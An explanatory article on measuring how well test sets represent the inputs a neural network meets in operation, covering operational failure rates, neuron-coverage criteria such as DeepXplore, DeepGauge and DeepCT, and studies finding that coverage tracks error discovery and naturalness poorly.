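# Measuring how well test sets cover the inputs a neural network meets in operation

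## What does it mean for a test set to cover the inputs a network will meet?

A neural network's test coverage measures how well the inputs engineers tested it on represent the inputs it receives in use. The second set is usually far larger. Engineers might test a car's camera system on a million images before release, and the cameras then take new images every second for years. Software researchers began proposing coverage measures for neural networks in 2017, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers on the subject. Most experiments in this field used small image classifiers from before 2025, so their results come from an earlier generation of AI, but newer networks still need tests that represent the inputs they will meet.

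### Networks, tests and operation

A neural network is made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A very common choice of function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's *activation*. With this function, a neuron with inputs 0.5 and 0.2, weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.3 has an activation of 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the first input falls to 0.1, the sum is −0.3 and the activation is zero. For a picture, the input layer holds the brightness of every pixel. Each layer's activations feed the next layer, until the last layer gives a score for each possible answer ("cat", "dog"). The network's answer is the one with the highest score.

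A training algorithm adjusts a network's weights on many labelled examples until the network's answers mostly agree with the labels. Engineers then evaluate the network on a *test set*, a finite collection of inputs that they kept apart from the training examples.

A neural network has no faulty line of code for a tester to correct after finding a wrong answer. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, concludes that a single failure proves little. One network mistook a picture of a panda for a gibbon, but that error alone does not make it defective, and a system that gets one image in 10,000 wrong may satisfy everybody. The failure rate is what counts, and it depends on the inputs the network meets.

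The *operational distribution* is the set of probabilities with which inputs occur when the network is in use (older reliability texts call it the operational profile). Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, use it to define an error rate, the *operational failure rate*, as a sum over every possible input x:

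$$\text{failure rate} = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\{N(x) \neq f(x)\} \times O_p(x)$$

N(x) is the network's answer, f(x) is the right answer, and O_p(x) is the probability of x in operation. The term in front is 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they agree. Each wrong answer therefore adds the probability of its input to the sum, so errors on common inputs count more than errors on rare ones. IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, calls this quantity the probability of failure on demand. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines it as the share of wrong answers in an endless stream of inputs from operation. The formula assumes that each input has one right answer. People sometimes label the same image differently, and then some error remains that no network could remove.

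### Why nobody can test every image

The sum runs over every possible input, which makes it infeasible to compute for images. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, uses grey images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with one of 256 brightness values. That allows 256^784 different images, a number with almost 1,900 digits. Juvonen and Siltanen (2025) calculate in *Recomposed realities* that there are 2^8,000,000 possible one-megapixel grey photographs, a number with about 2.4 million digits. A machine that had checked a billion billion images a second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^36.

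Almost all possible images are meaningless, and setting every pixel at random produces static. Photographs of faces, streets or digits fill a tiny part of pixel space. Researchers usually describe that part with the *manifold hypothesis*, the idea that realistic images lie on or near a thin, curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates this with faces. Moving along the surface changes the pose or expression and still gives a face, whereas blending two photographs pixel by pixel generally gives an implausible image.

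Estimates of the surface's dimension are rough, but those in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) are all far below the number of pixels. The survey applied eight estimation methods to 698 images of a sculpted face, each 64 × 64 pixels. Only the camera position (two numbers) and the lighting (one number) vary between the images, so researchers think the dimension is three, but the estimates ranged from 3.5 to 25.7. For images of handwritten 1s, which have 784 pixels, the accepted range is 8 to 11. Seven of the methods gave values between about 8 and 15, and the eighth gave 85. *3L-D* (2026), a paper on low-light photography, notes that the surface may also be in several pieces, with different classes of image occupying separate regions of different dimension.

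This helps testers decide where to look, but it doesn't make exhaustive testing possible, since ten steps along each of ten dimensions already make ten billion images. It also defines a *valid input* as one from the distribution engineers built the network for. Static and photographs of horses are both invalid, or out-of-distribution, inputs for a digit reader.

*Adversarial examples* fit this division badly. They are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network errs, as in the panda case. They still look like ordinary pictures to a person, but a camera would hardly ever produce those exact patterns by itself. Whether they belong in a test set depends on whether anyone will attack the system in use. In its 2024 concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, asks developers to consider adversarial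 cases and out-of-distribution cases as two additional sets of tests, beyond those from normal and rare operating conditions.

Many of the measures need to locate the realistic region without a person looking at every image, so researchers use a *generative model*, which is trained on examples and can then produce new ones and, in some designs, estimate how probable a given input is. A common design in this work is the *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which joins two networks. An encoder reduces each image to a few numbers, called its code (perhaps ten numbers in place of 784), and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from them. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises codes that stray from a bell curve around zero. It also shifts each code slightly at random before decoding, so neighbouring codes tend to decode to similar images. After training, decoding a random point from the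 bell curve usually gives a new image that resembles the training examples. The space of codes is called the *latent space*, and testers can record which parts of it their tests have reached.

### Three aims under one word

People use "coverage" for three different aims. The first is to exercise every kind of input at least once, which aviation texts call completeness. The second is to have a *representative test set*, in which each kind of input makes up the same share of the tests as it does of real use. The third is to find faults. EASA defines completeness and representativeness separately, and requires both, relative to the *operational design domain*, the conditions under which engineers designed the system to work.

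A made-up example shows how much the aims differ. A car's camera network errs on 1% of day images and 10% of night images, and 90% of the images it meets in operation are day images. Its operational failure rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. Three testers can each use 1,000 images.

| Test set | Kinds exercised | Errors to expect | Error rate the tester reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 day, 500 night | 2 of 2 | 55 | 5.5% |
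| 900 day, 100 night | 2 of 2 | 19 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 night | 1 of 2 | 100 | 10% |

The even split and the 90:10 split both cover day and night completely, so both score 100% on coverage, yet the even split gives a failure rate almost three times as high. The all-night set is the least complete of the three but finds the most errors, although its hundred *fault-revealing inputs* could all come from one fault, such as mishandling glare from oncoming headlights. The even split is still usable, because a tester who knows the 90:10 ratio can recover the 1.9% failure rate by giving each result an importance weight.

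Wiesbrock gives a similar example with dogs and cats. A system recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two competent testers each pick 1,000 pictures, one mostly cats and the other mostly dogs, and report accuracies of 94% and 86%. At the German ratio of about three dogs to four cats, the true accuracy is 90.7%. Language models have the same problem. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. Nobody had measured which mix of questions real users bring, and accuracy would be 87% if nine in ten resembled the easier set but 59% if nine in ten resembled the harder one.

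Representative test sets tend to miss rare inputs. If one kind of input makes up one in 10,000 of those in operation, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. So completeness and representativeness conflict in test sets of practical size. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on aircraft, treats them as two steps in a loop: check the proportions, then check that all the required combinations occur, and repeat if either check fails. It measures a mismatch in proportions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all kinds, where P is a kind's share in operation and Q its share in the test set. The divergence is zero when the shares agree. For the even split of day and night it is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), about 0.37. The paper's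 scale, offered as engineering guidance, rates anything from 0.30 to 0.50 as "poor", so this test set has poor proportions even though it is complete.

Measuring coverage this way requires knowing how often each kind of input occurs in operation. The simplest way to express this is a list of probabilities, one for each kind of input. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes how to estimate such a list from a log of past use, but logs are often short and can miss important groups of users. Where no real data exist, Stefani and colleagues use simulations, then a statistical assumption with some physical reason behind it, then expert judgement. If all of those fail, they flag the parameter as undefined. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives an interval for representativeness instead of a single value, because the true distribution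 can never be known from limited data.

It also presupposes a sensible list of kinds, and the day and night example makes this look easier than it is. Suppose that the 10% error rate at night is an average of 4% on lit streets, where five-sixths of the night images come from, and 40% on unlit roads. A tester who collects night images only in town, where the streets are lit, has covered "night" in exactly the right proportion but reports an overall failure rate of 1.3%, which is too low. Wiesbrock proposes dividing the kinds further until the network probably fails equally often on any sample from the same kind. He admits that hardly anyone can do this systematically, but argues that a rough division is still better than none. For images, there may be no full list to divide. EASA concedes that it is impossible to codify every possible background.

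### What a coverage criterion has to satisfy

The idea of coverage came from software testing. In safety-critical systems it has traditionally meant the share of a program's structure, such as its statements or branches, that the tests have run. In 2017, neuron coverage extended the idea to neural networks. It is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. The analogy is loose, because a neuron lacks the clear meaning that a program variable has. Bensalem and colleagues warn that such measures may therefore be unrelated to the properties that testers care about.

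The software tradition does supply a standard for the measures themselves. A *coverage criterion* is a rule that lists things a test set should exercise, so that a tester can report the share exercised. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, require three properties of such criteria. Adding tests must never lower the score. The order in which the tests run must not affect it. The score must also have a known maximum, because otherwise testers can't turn it into a percentage or say when to stop testing.

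Kim and colleagues use Neural Coverage, a criterion that Yuan and colleagues published in 2023, to show what goes wrong when a score can fall as tests are added or depends on their order. Neural Coverage adds up variances and covariances of activations, so it rises as activations spread out. If two tests give a single neuron activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set includes every test in the smaller one. Yuan and colleagues had proposed updating the score only when it rises, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. If the ±5 tests run first, the score goes to 25 and then to 62.5, but if the ±10 tests run first, it stays at 100. In experiments on actual networks, Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could lower the score by as much as 10.42%. They grant that this type of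 score can still guide a program that generates tests, since the program only has to increase the score.

Criteria that count discrete items avoid the first problem because an item stays covered once a test has covered it. The aim of exercising every kind of input therefore suits a coverage criterion well, once somebody has fixed the list of kinds. The other two aims do not. Adding 800 night images to the 900 day and 100 night images that matched operation exactly returns the set to an even split. The extra tests make the set less representative, though they probably reveal about 80 more errors. The number of faults found so far never falls and does not depend on the order of the tests, but it cannot be reported as a share of the total because nobody knows how many faults the network has.

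## What do neuron-coverage criteria count?

Neuron coverage was a response to the failure of code coverage on neural networks. A program that runs a network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and it executes the same lines whatever the input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *DeepXplore* by running ten randomly chosen test inputs through each of fifteen networks, three for each of five tasks: reading handwritten digits, classifying photographs, steering a car, and detecting malicious PDF files and Android apps. The ten inputs executed 100% of the code in every network but activated at most 34% of the neurons, and at most 1.5% in the photograph classifiers.

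Pei and colleagues treat a neuron like a program statement. Each neuron tends to respond to some feature of the input, such as an edge or a wheel, so a neuron that no test has activated resembles a line that no test has run. As evidence, they compared the neurons that pairs of images activated in a digit-reading network with 268 neurons. Each image activated about 84 of them. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, and images of different digits shared 46. Different kinds of input do activate partly different neurons, although even images of different digits shared more than half of them.

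### Neuron coverage worked by hand

As a formula, neuron coverage is:

$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \ \text{for at least one}\ x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

N is the set of neurons, T is the test set, out(n, x) is the activation of neuron n on input x, and t is the threshold. (The formula in the DeepXplore paper has the symbol for "every x", but the text makes clear that one input is enough.)

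*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example small enough to calculate by hand. The network takes two numbers, a and b, and has two hidden layers, called A and B here, with three neurons each. Negative sums become zero.

| Neuron | Sum | Activation for (0, 1) | Activation for (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4a + b | 1 | 0 |
| A2 | −2b | 0 | 2 |
| A3 | b − a | 1 | 0 |
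| B1 | 2·A1 − 7·A2 + A3 | 3 | 0 |
| B2 | 3·A1 + 6·A2 − 5·A3 | 0 | 12 |
| B3 | −A1 + 4·A2 + 9·A3 | 8 | 8 |

With a threshold of 0, the input (0, 1) activates A1, A3, B1 and B3, so neuron coverage is 4 of 6, or 67%. With a threshold of 5, it activates only B3, so coverage is 1 of 6, or 17%. Adding the input (0, −1) raises coverage to 100% at threshold 0 and 33% at threshold 5.

Activations in one layer may be much larger than in another, which makes a single threshold for the whole network awkward. In such cases, Pei and colleagues rescaled each layer for each input by subtracting the layer's smallest activation and dividing by the difference between its largest and smallest. For the input (0, 1), layer B's activations of 3, 0 and 8 become 0.375, 0 and 1, while layer A's activations of 1, 0 and 1 stay the same. With a threshold of 0.75, the covered neurons are A1, A3 and B3, half of the six.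 B1 is not covered, even though its original activation of 3 is higher than A1's 1, because B3's activation is 8. The most active neuron in a layer gets the value 1 however weakly it responded, so almost any input covers at least one neuron per layer.

DeepXplore is also a tool that generates tests. It changes an ordinary input in small steps until networks trained for the same task disagree about it, so at least one of them must be wrong, and nobody has to label the input. The tool can also raise the activation of a neuron that no test has activated yet. It found thousands of disagreements, including one where a steering network would steer into a guardrail when the road image was slightly darker. The benefit of the coverage goal is less clear. In three runs on digits, it raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements found, in one run from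 871 to 776. The generated images differed more from their originals, which Pei and colleagues call greater diversity, but this does not measure how much the generated images differ from one another.

### Finer divisions of a neuron's activations

A threshold divides a neuron's activations into only two classes. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed finer divisions. They first run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest activation. *K-multisection neuron coverage* divides this range into k equal sections and reports the share of sections, over all neurons, that at least one test reaches:

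$$\text{k-multisection coverage} = \frac{\text{sections reached, summed over all neurons}}{k \times |N|}$$

Suppose a neuron's activations ranged from 0 to 8 in training, and this range is divided into k = 4 sections, each 2 wide. Four tests give activations of 0.5, 1.7, 7.2 and 9.1. The first two fall in the bottom section, the third falls in the top section, and the fourth is outside the range. The neuron's coverage is 2 of 4 sections, or 50%. If k is 8, the same tests reach 3 of 8 sections, and coverage falls to 37.5%.

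The test at 9.1 counts toward two other DeepGauge criteria. *Neuron boundary coverage* counts the regions below and above each neuron's training range, and the tests here have reached the upper one but not the lower. *Strong neuron activation coverage* counts only the upper region. Ma and colleagues reasoned that defects may lie in these regions as well as in the training range.

Some of these scores can never reach 100%. A single test gives each neuron one activation, so it reaches at most one section per neuron. For photograph classifiers, Ma and colleagues used 5,000 test images and, in one setting, 10,000 sections per neuron, so no set of 5,000 images could have scored above 50%. The two networks scored 13.5% and 22.8%. Boundary coverage has a similar limit. If a neuron turns negative sums into zero, and some training image has left it at zero, no input can take it below its training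 range. The highest achievable score is therefore below 100% and usually unknown, so scores like these don't show what percentage of the achievable coverage the tests reached.

*Top-k neuron coverage*, also from DeepGauge, is the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test. It uses no thresholds or training ranges. In the six-neuron network with k = 1, the input (0, −1) covers A2 and B2. A related measure counts *top-k neuron patterns*, the different combinations of top-k neurons across all layers. The 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 patterns in each of the two classifiers, even with k = 1, so the pattern count gave little information beyond the number of photographs.

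### Combinations of neurons

Pei and colleagues illustrate the need for better testing with a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces. One of its neurons may respond to noses and another to red. A picture of a clown's red nose activates both, and the network might mistake it for a car. Neuron coverage doesn't require a test of this combination, because an ordinary face covers the nose neuron and a red car covers the red one.

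Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) count such combinations directly in *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*. Their method, DeepCT, uses an idea from software testing, where most faults involve only a few settings at once. It treats a neuron as on if its activation is above zero and off otherwise, so two neurons in the same layer have four possible combinations: both on, both off, or either one on alone.

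In their example, a layer has four neurons and the test set has four inputs. One input activates no neurons, another activates the second and fourth, another the first and third, and the last activates all four. There are six pairs of neurons. The tests produce all four on/off combinations for four of these pairs, so *sparse* coverage is 4 of 6, or 67%. *Dense* coverage counts individual combinations, and the tests produce 20 of 24, or 83%. The other four are missing because the first and third neurons were always on or off together, as were the second and fourth. The last input alone would give 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.

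Dense coverage is t-way coverage applied to neurons, here with t = 2. The number of combinations rises steeply with t. A layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs, which give 19,800 combinations in total, but it has almost 1.3 million combinations when t = 3.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues also generated tests to cover these combinations in two digit-reading networks. Once DeepCT had worked through all the layers, nearly 10% of its tests were adversarial examples, while random changes to the same images produced none. The comparison favours DeepCT because the researchers had started with 1,000 images and removed the 266 for which random changes had already produced an error in one of the networks. Random testing therefore had little chance of finding errors with the rest.

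### Showing that one neuron affects the next

Covering a combination within a layer does not show that it affects the next layer. To look for such effects, Sun and colleagues adapted *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), a criterion from avionics guidance for the most safety-critical software. MC/DC requires tests in which each condition in a decision changes the outcome on its own. Take a program that acts if (a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4. A tester can hold b at 1 and c at 5, then try a = 4 and a = 2. The program acts in the first case but not the second, which shows that the condition on a can change the outcome. The conditions on b and c need similar pairs of tests.

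For networks, Sun and colleagues treat a neuron as the decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions. They also allow groups of neurons, which they call features. *Sign-sign coverage* counts pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. Two test inputs cover a pair if the earlier neuron's sum changes sign between the two inputs, no other neuron in its layer changes sign, and the later neuron's sum also changes sign. Zero counts as positive.

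Their example uses the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1) in the six-neuron network. The sum in A1 goes from 0.4 to −1 and changes sign. A2 goes from 0 to 2 and A3 from −0.1 to −1, so neither changes sign. B1 goes from 0.8 to −14 and also changes sign. The two inputs therefore cover the pair A1 and B1.

However, A1 caused little of the change in B1. B1 adds twice A1's activation and subtracts seven times A2's. Switching off A1 alone would have lowered B1 from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as positive. The remaining drop of 14 came from A2's rise from 0 to 2, which the criterion ignores because A2 kept its sign. Because a neuron can change a great deal without changing sign, while a true-or-false condition in a program has only two values, sign-sign coverage is weaker evidence of an independent effect than MC/DC is in ordinary software.

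Sun and colleagues added three variants because signs miss part of a network's behaviour. Value-sign coverage counts cases in which the later neuron changes sign although no neuron in the earlier layer does. Sign-value coverage requires one earlier neuron to change sign and the later one to change substantially in value. Value-value coverage is based on changes of value in both layers. The tester has to decide how large a change must be to count as substantial.

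*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon, 2019) combines this approach with DeepCT's. Its criterion takes two neurons in one layer and one in the next, and counts the on-off combinations of each triplet. Ten random inputs scored only 8.9% on average in three small digit-reading networks. The largest network, with 268 neurons, has 651,720 triplets.

### How the threshold changes the figure

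A neuron-coverage percentage means little without its threshold. Pei and colleagues ran all 10,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST test set through three networks and, with a threshold of 0.75, measured coverage of 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%. Sun and colleagues measured almost 100% coverage on each of ten networks with only 25 MNIST images.

A test set 400 times smaller reached higher coverage mainly because a neuron counted as covered as soon as its activation was above zero. The networks also differed, and Sun and colleagues had given the black pixels in their 25 images faint random brightness to raise coverage. They wanted to show how easily a tester can get a high score, and none of the images was an adversarial example. Sekhon needed only two images to activate every neuron in the smallest of the three digit networks at a threshold of 0, since most images activate nearly all of its neurons.

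Another of Sekhon's figures is hard to reconcile with this. Sekhon reports that ten random inputs reached an average coverage of 30.5% on the three networks with a threshold of 0. That is exactly the average of the figures that Pei and colleagues reported for ten random inputs with a threshold of 0.75 (32.7%, 33.1% and 25.7%), so the stated threshold may be a mistake.

Thresholds vary even within one paper. Pei and colleagues used 0.75 to compare neuron coverage with code coverage, 0.25 to study the diversity of generated images, and 0 for most of the test generation. When they measured how quickly DeepXplore reached 100% neuron coverage, they left out the fully connected layers, where each neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, because some neurons there were very hard to activate. Guo and colleagues give 0.5 and 0.75 as typical thresholds.

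The DeepGauge criteria replace the threshold with other settings that affect the score just as much. On one digit network, the MNIST test set reached 70.4% k-multisection coverage with 1,000 sections and 39.7% with 10,000. On another, boundary coverage fell from 43.3% to 8.7% when Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues widened each neuron's training range on both sides by one standard deviation of its activations.

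### Why the criteria say nothing about probability

With all of these criteria, an item counts as covered once the tests have reached it, and reaching it again does not change the score. The score therefore does not estimate how often inputs that reach the item will occur in operation.

Suppose a tester has equal numbers of day and night images and uses each day image nine times, to match a camera that records nine day images for every night image. Neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, top-k coverage, sign-sign coverage and DeepCT coverage stay the same, because the set contains no new images. This example is artificial, but real test sets can also differ greatly in their proportions and still have similar coverage scores.

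The criteria don't distinguish valid inputs from invalid ones. An image of static that activates a new neuron raises neuron coverage as much as a photograph that does.

DeepGauge comes closest to using probabilities, because its ranges come from training data. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues considered estimating how each neuron's activations are distributed, but judged that this would take too much computation for networks of practical size, and kept only the lowest and highest values. A section of a neuron's range therefore counts the same whether half of the training images reach it or only one does, and a single odd training image can stretch the range. Boundary coverage even favours improbable inputs because, as Ma and colleagues note, inputs that resemble the training data rarely leave the training range. Later measures, such as surprise adequacy, compare a test's activations with those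 of the training data in more detail.

### Which criteria researchers still use

The 2017 and 2018 criteria remain in use, and researchers keep adding to them. Among criteria that use the internals of ordinary layered networks, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that about a third count single neurons, 27% measure whole layers, 35% follow paths through several layers, and 4% count connections. In 2023, FalsifyAI extended neuron coverage to networks that control machines, counting a neuron only if it stays active for a set length of time. Another 2023 project used DeepGauge's training ranges to monitor a network in operation, lowering a confidence score when activations fell outside them.

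Nearly all of the early work was on image classifiers. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the criteria to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They first had to decide what counts as a neuron. Each block of a transformer has an attention module, which relates every piece of text to the others, and a small layered network. Ren and colleagues counted the outputs of both, along with the activations in the middle of the small network, but not the intermediate quantities from which the attention module calculates its weights. A different choice would change the number of neurons and so the coverage percentage.

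The researchers kept neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage and strong activation coverage, and added two recent criteria, Neural Coverage (NLC) and one based on causal links between neurons. They excluded others that required too much computation. The number of combinations in DeepCT grows exponentially, and sign-sign coverage compares every test input with every other, about 50 million pairs for 10,000 inputs. They also judged that the top-k criteria required too much computation for models of this size.

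The results gave little evidence that the criteria help find errors. Texts that made a model err added only 0.32% more coverage than texts with harmless changes. The criteria were better at detecting whether a test set was varied. All of them require access to a model's activations, so Ren and colleagues could study only open models, the newest of which was a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA from 2023.

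## Does higher neuron coverage mean more faults found or more natural inputs?

The early evidence for the criteria came mostly from adversarial examples. In 2018 Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues added adversarial images to ordinary test sets, and most of their DeepGauge scores rose. "DeepTest", a paper from the same year on testing steering networks with altered road images, reported preliminary evidence that higher neuron coverage goes with more errors. Testers could easily conclude from these results that they should aim for high coverage.

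The DeepGauge result is weak evidence that higher coverage means more faults found. Coverage scores can't fall when testers add images, so some rise was likely whatever they added. Choosing tests by coverage also requires the reverse relationship, that inputs which raise coverage tend to cause errors.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, proposed another explanation for the early successes. The finer criteria divide a network's behaviour into many small regions, for example 268,000 in a network with 268 neurons and 1,000 sections per neuron. In a preliminary study, they found adversarial examples throughout these regions, while natural images were very sparse. A tool that searches for errors will therefore find some almost anywhere, whether or not it also tries to reach new regions. They concluded that the search for errors,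 not the high coverage, had probably found the faults. The DeepXplore results fit this explanation, since the tool found fewer disagreements with a coverage goal than without one.

### Attacks that also raise coverage

A better test keeps the search for errors the same and changes only the coverage. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) did roughly this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They began with two standard attacks, methods of making adversarial examples. Both use the network's weights to calculate which small changes to the pixels increase its error most. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats such changes while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) has no fixed limit but searches for the smallest change that causes an error.

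To both attacks they added a *regularizer*, an extra term that rewards even activations. With this term, the CW attack looks for the change δ to an image x that makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$\alpha \cdot L(h(x+\delta), y) + \|\delta\| + \lambda \sum_{l} \text{KL}(\text{out}_l(x+\delta), U)$$

The first term is small when the network h gets the answer y wrong, and the second is small when the change is small. The third term, which is new, measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the activations of each targeted layer l and a uniform distribution U, in which all neurons are equally active. The number λ sets the weight of this term.

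Suppose a layer has four neurons, and one accounts for 70% of the total activation while the others account for 10% each. The divergence is 0.7 × ln(2.8) + 3 × 0.1 × ln(0.4), about 0.45. If the shares change to 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, it falls to about 0.05. The attack can therefore reduce the sum by increasing the activation of less active neurons, which tends to raise neuron coverage.

The regularizer usually increased neuron coverage. At a threshold of 0.2, the original images covered 22.8% of neurons on average, and the regularizer increased this figure by an average of 17%. The results were less reliable at high thresholds. In one steering network, coverage at a threshold of 0.75 fell by 16% on average, perhaps because the regularizer also pulls very active neurons down towards the mean.

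Harel-Canada and colleagues used eight networks with between 478 and 563,210 neurons. Four read digits, two sorted small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and two steered a car. Each test set began as 100 images. The researchers varied the attack, the targeted layer, the permitted size of the change and λ (from 0 to 100,000), which produced 2,095 test sets with more than 200,000 images in total.

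For each network, attack and threshold, they calculated how coverage correlated with the share of images the network got wrong, how natural the images looked, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and they called it strong from 0.7 upwards and weak below 0.3, in either direction. Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds make 64 results each for wrong answers and spread. For naturalness they used only four networks but two scores, which also makes 64.

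| Quality compared with coverage | Better with higher coverage | Of these, strong | Worse with higher coverage | Of these, strong | No value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 23 | 2 | 33 | 1 | 8 |
| Naturalness | 20 | 1 | 44 | 10 | 0 |
| Evenness of answers | 39 | 3 | 21 | 2 | 4 |

The two strong positive correlations between neuron coverage and errors both came from one digit network under the CW attack. They were 0.76 at a threshold of 0.2 and 0.75 at a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0, the same network and attack gave −0.67. A similar digit network with fewer layers gave −0.23 under the same attack at a threshold of 0.2.

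Harel-Canada and colleagues took the 33 negative results to imply that raising coverage is likely to harm defect detection. That claim is too strong for their results, because only one of the 33 is strong and 23 are weak. The results do show that coverage had no stable relationship with errors, so a tester could not have guessed from a test set's coverage alone whether it would find many errors.

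Their results for different values of λ, the weight on coverage, are more direct evidence that seeking coverage as well as errors produces fewer errors. The attacks fooled the networks on 65% of images on average when λ was 0, on 53% when it was 1, and on 35% when it was 100,000. Adding any other goal would probably also have made the attacks less effective at causing errors, so the fall may have little to do with coverage in particular.

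### How natural are the images?

The evidence on naturalness is stronger. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured naturalness with two scores developed to judge generative models. Both use Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs.

The *Inception Score* (IS) is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images as a set cover many labels. It compares the classifier's probabilities for each image, p(y|x), with the average probabilities for the whole set, p(y):

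$$\text{IS} = \exp\left(\text{average over } x \text{ of } \text{KL}(p(y|x),\, p(y))\right)$$

With two labels, the score ranges from 1 to 2. It is 2 if the classifier labels half the images as cats and the other half as dogs, each with probability 1. It is 1 if the classifier gives every image an equal probability of being a cat or a dog. It is also 1 if the classifier labels every image as a cat with probability 1, because the set has no variety.

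The *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID) measures how far apart two sets of images are, using the features that the classifier extracts from each image and treating those features as bell curves. For a single feature with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the distance is (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)². If the original images have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and the altered images have 6 and 2, the distance is 4 + 1 = 5. Lower values mean that the altered images are closer to the originals. In the paper that introduced it, the FID captured similarity better than the IS and agreed well with people's judgements of visual quality.

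Neither score fully measures naturalness, and Harel-Canada and colleagues grant that nobody has a definitive measure. They left out the digit networks because both scores are tuned to photographs with a foreground and a background. The IS doesn't compare the images with real ones, so a strange picture that the classifier labels a dog with high confidence can raise a test set's score. The FID does compare them, but a realistic photograph taken in fog would count against a test set if the original images showed only clear weather. Both scores apply to sets, and neither estimates how probable an image is in operation.

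Subject to those limits, higher coverage mostly went with less natural images, in 20 of the 32 results for the IS and 24 of the 32 for the FID. Ten of the eleven strong correlations were unfavourable. For example, one test set had coverage of 29%, an IS of 1.97 and an FID of 0.10, while another had coverage of 33%, an IS of 1.48 and an FID of 2.96. The images in the second set are visibly noisier.

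They overstate the finding once, writing that increasing coverage "invariably increases FID". The correlation had the opposite sign in 8 of their 32 results, although 7 of those were weak. More than half of the PGD results were also not statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to PGD's fixed limit on how much each pixel can change, which leaves little room for images to differ in naturalness.

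### Answers that drift towards one class

The measure of evenness comes from ecology, where Pielou's evenness describes how equally a community is divided among species. Here the "species" are the classes that the network predicts:

$$\text{evenness} = \frac{-\sum_k p_k \log p_k}{\log C}$$

C is the number of classes and p_k is the share of answers that go to class k. Evenness is 1 if every class gets the same number of answers and 0 if one class gets them all. Harel-Canada and colleagues wanted tests to produce varied answers, but concluded that raising coverage biases the answers towards a few classes.

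The correlations don't support this as a general rule. They were positive in 39 cases and negative in 21, and the average was above zero for both attacks at all four thresholds. The case for bias depends on a separate experiment with one digit network. The researchers took 30 correctly recognised images of each digit and raised the coverage of this set by about 40%. Afterwards 45% of all the answers were "8". (They report an evenness of 0.26 for this set. That can't be right if the commonest answer had a 45% share, since the formula then gives at least 0.41.)

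They had expected a bias toward 8s. In an earlier step, they measured the coverage of 100 images of each digit at ten thresholds and ranked the digits. The 8s were near the top, with an average rank of 2.1, and the 6s were last, at 8.6. An algorithm can therefore raise coverage by changing other digits until the network responds to them as it does to an 8. The experiment shows how the bias can arise but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

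The researchers also examined images that DeepXplore and DeepTest had generated. For DeepXplore, none of the correlations between neuron coverage and errors, naturalness or evenness was strongly favourable, and for DeepTest only one was. Many of the road images had turned completely white but were still labelled with their original steering angles, so the network's errors on them were meaningless.

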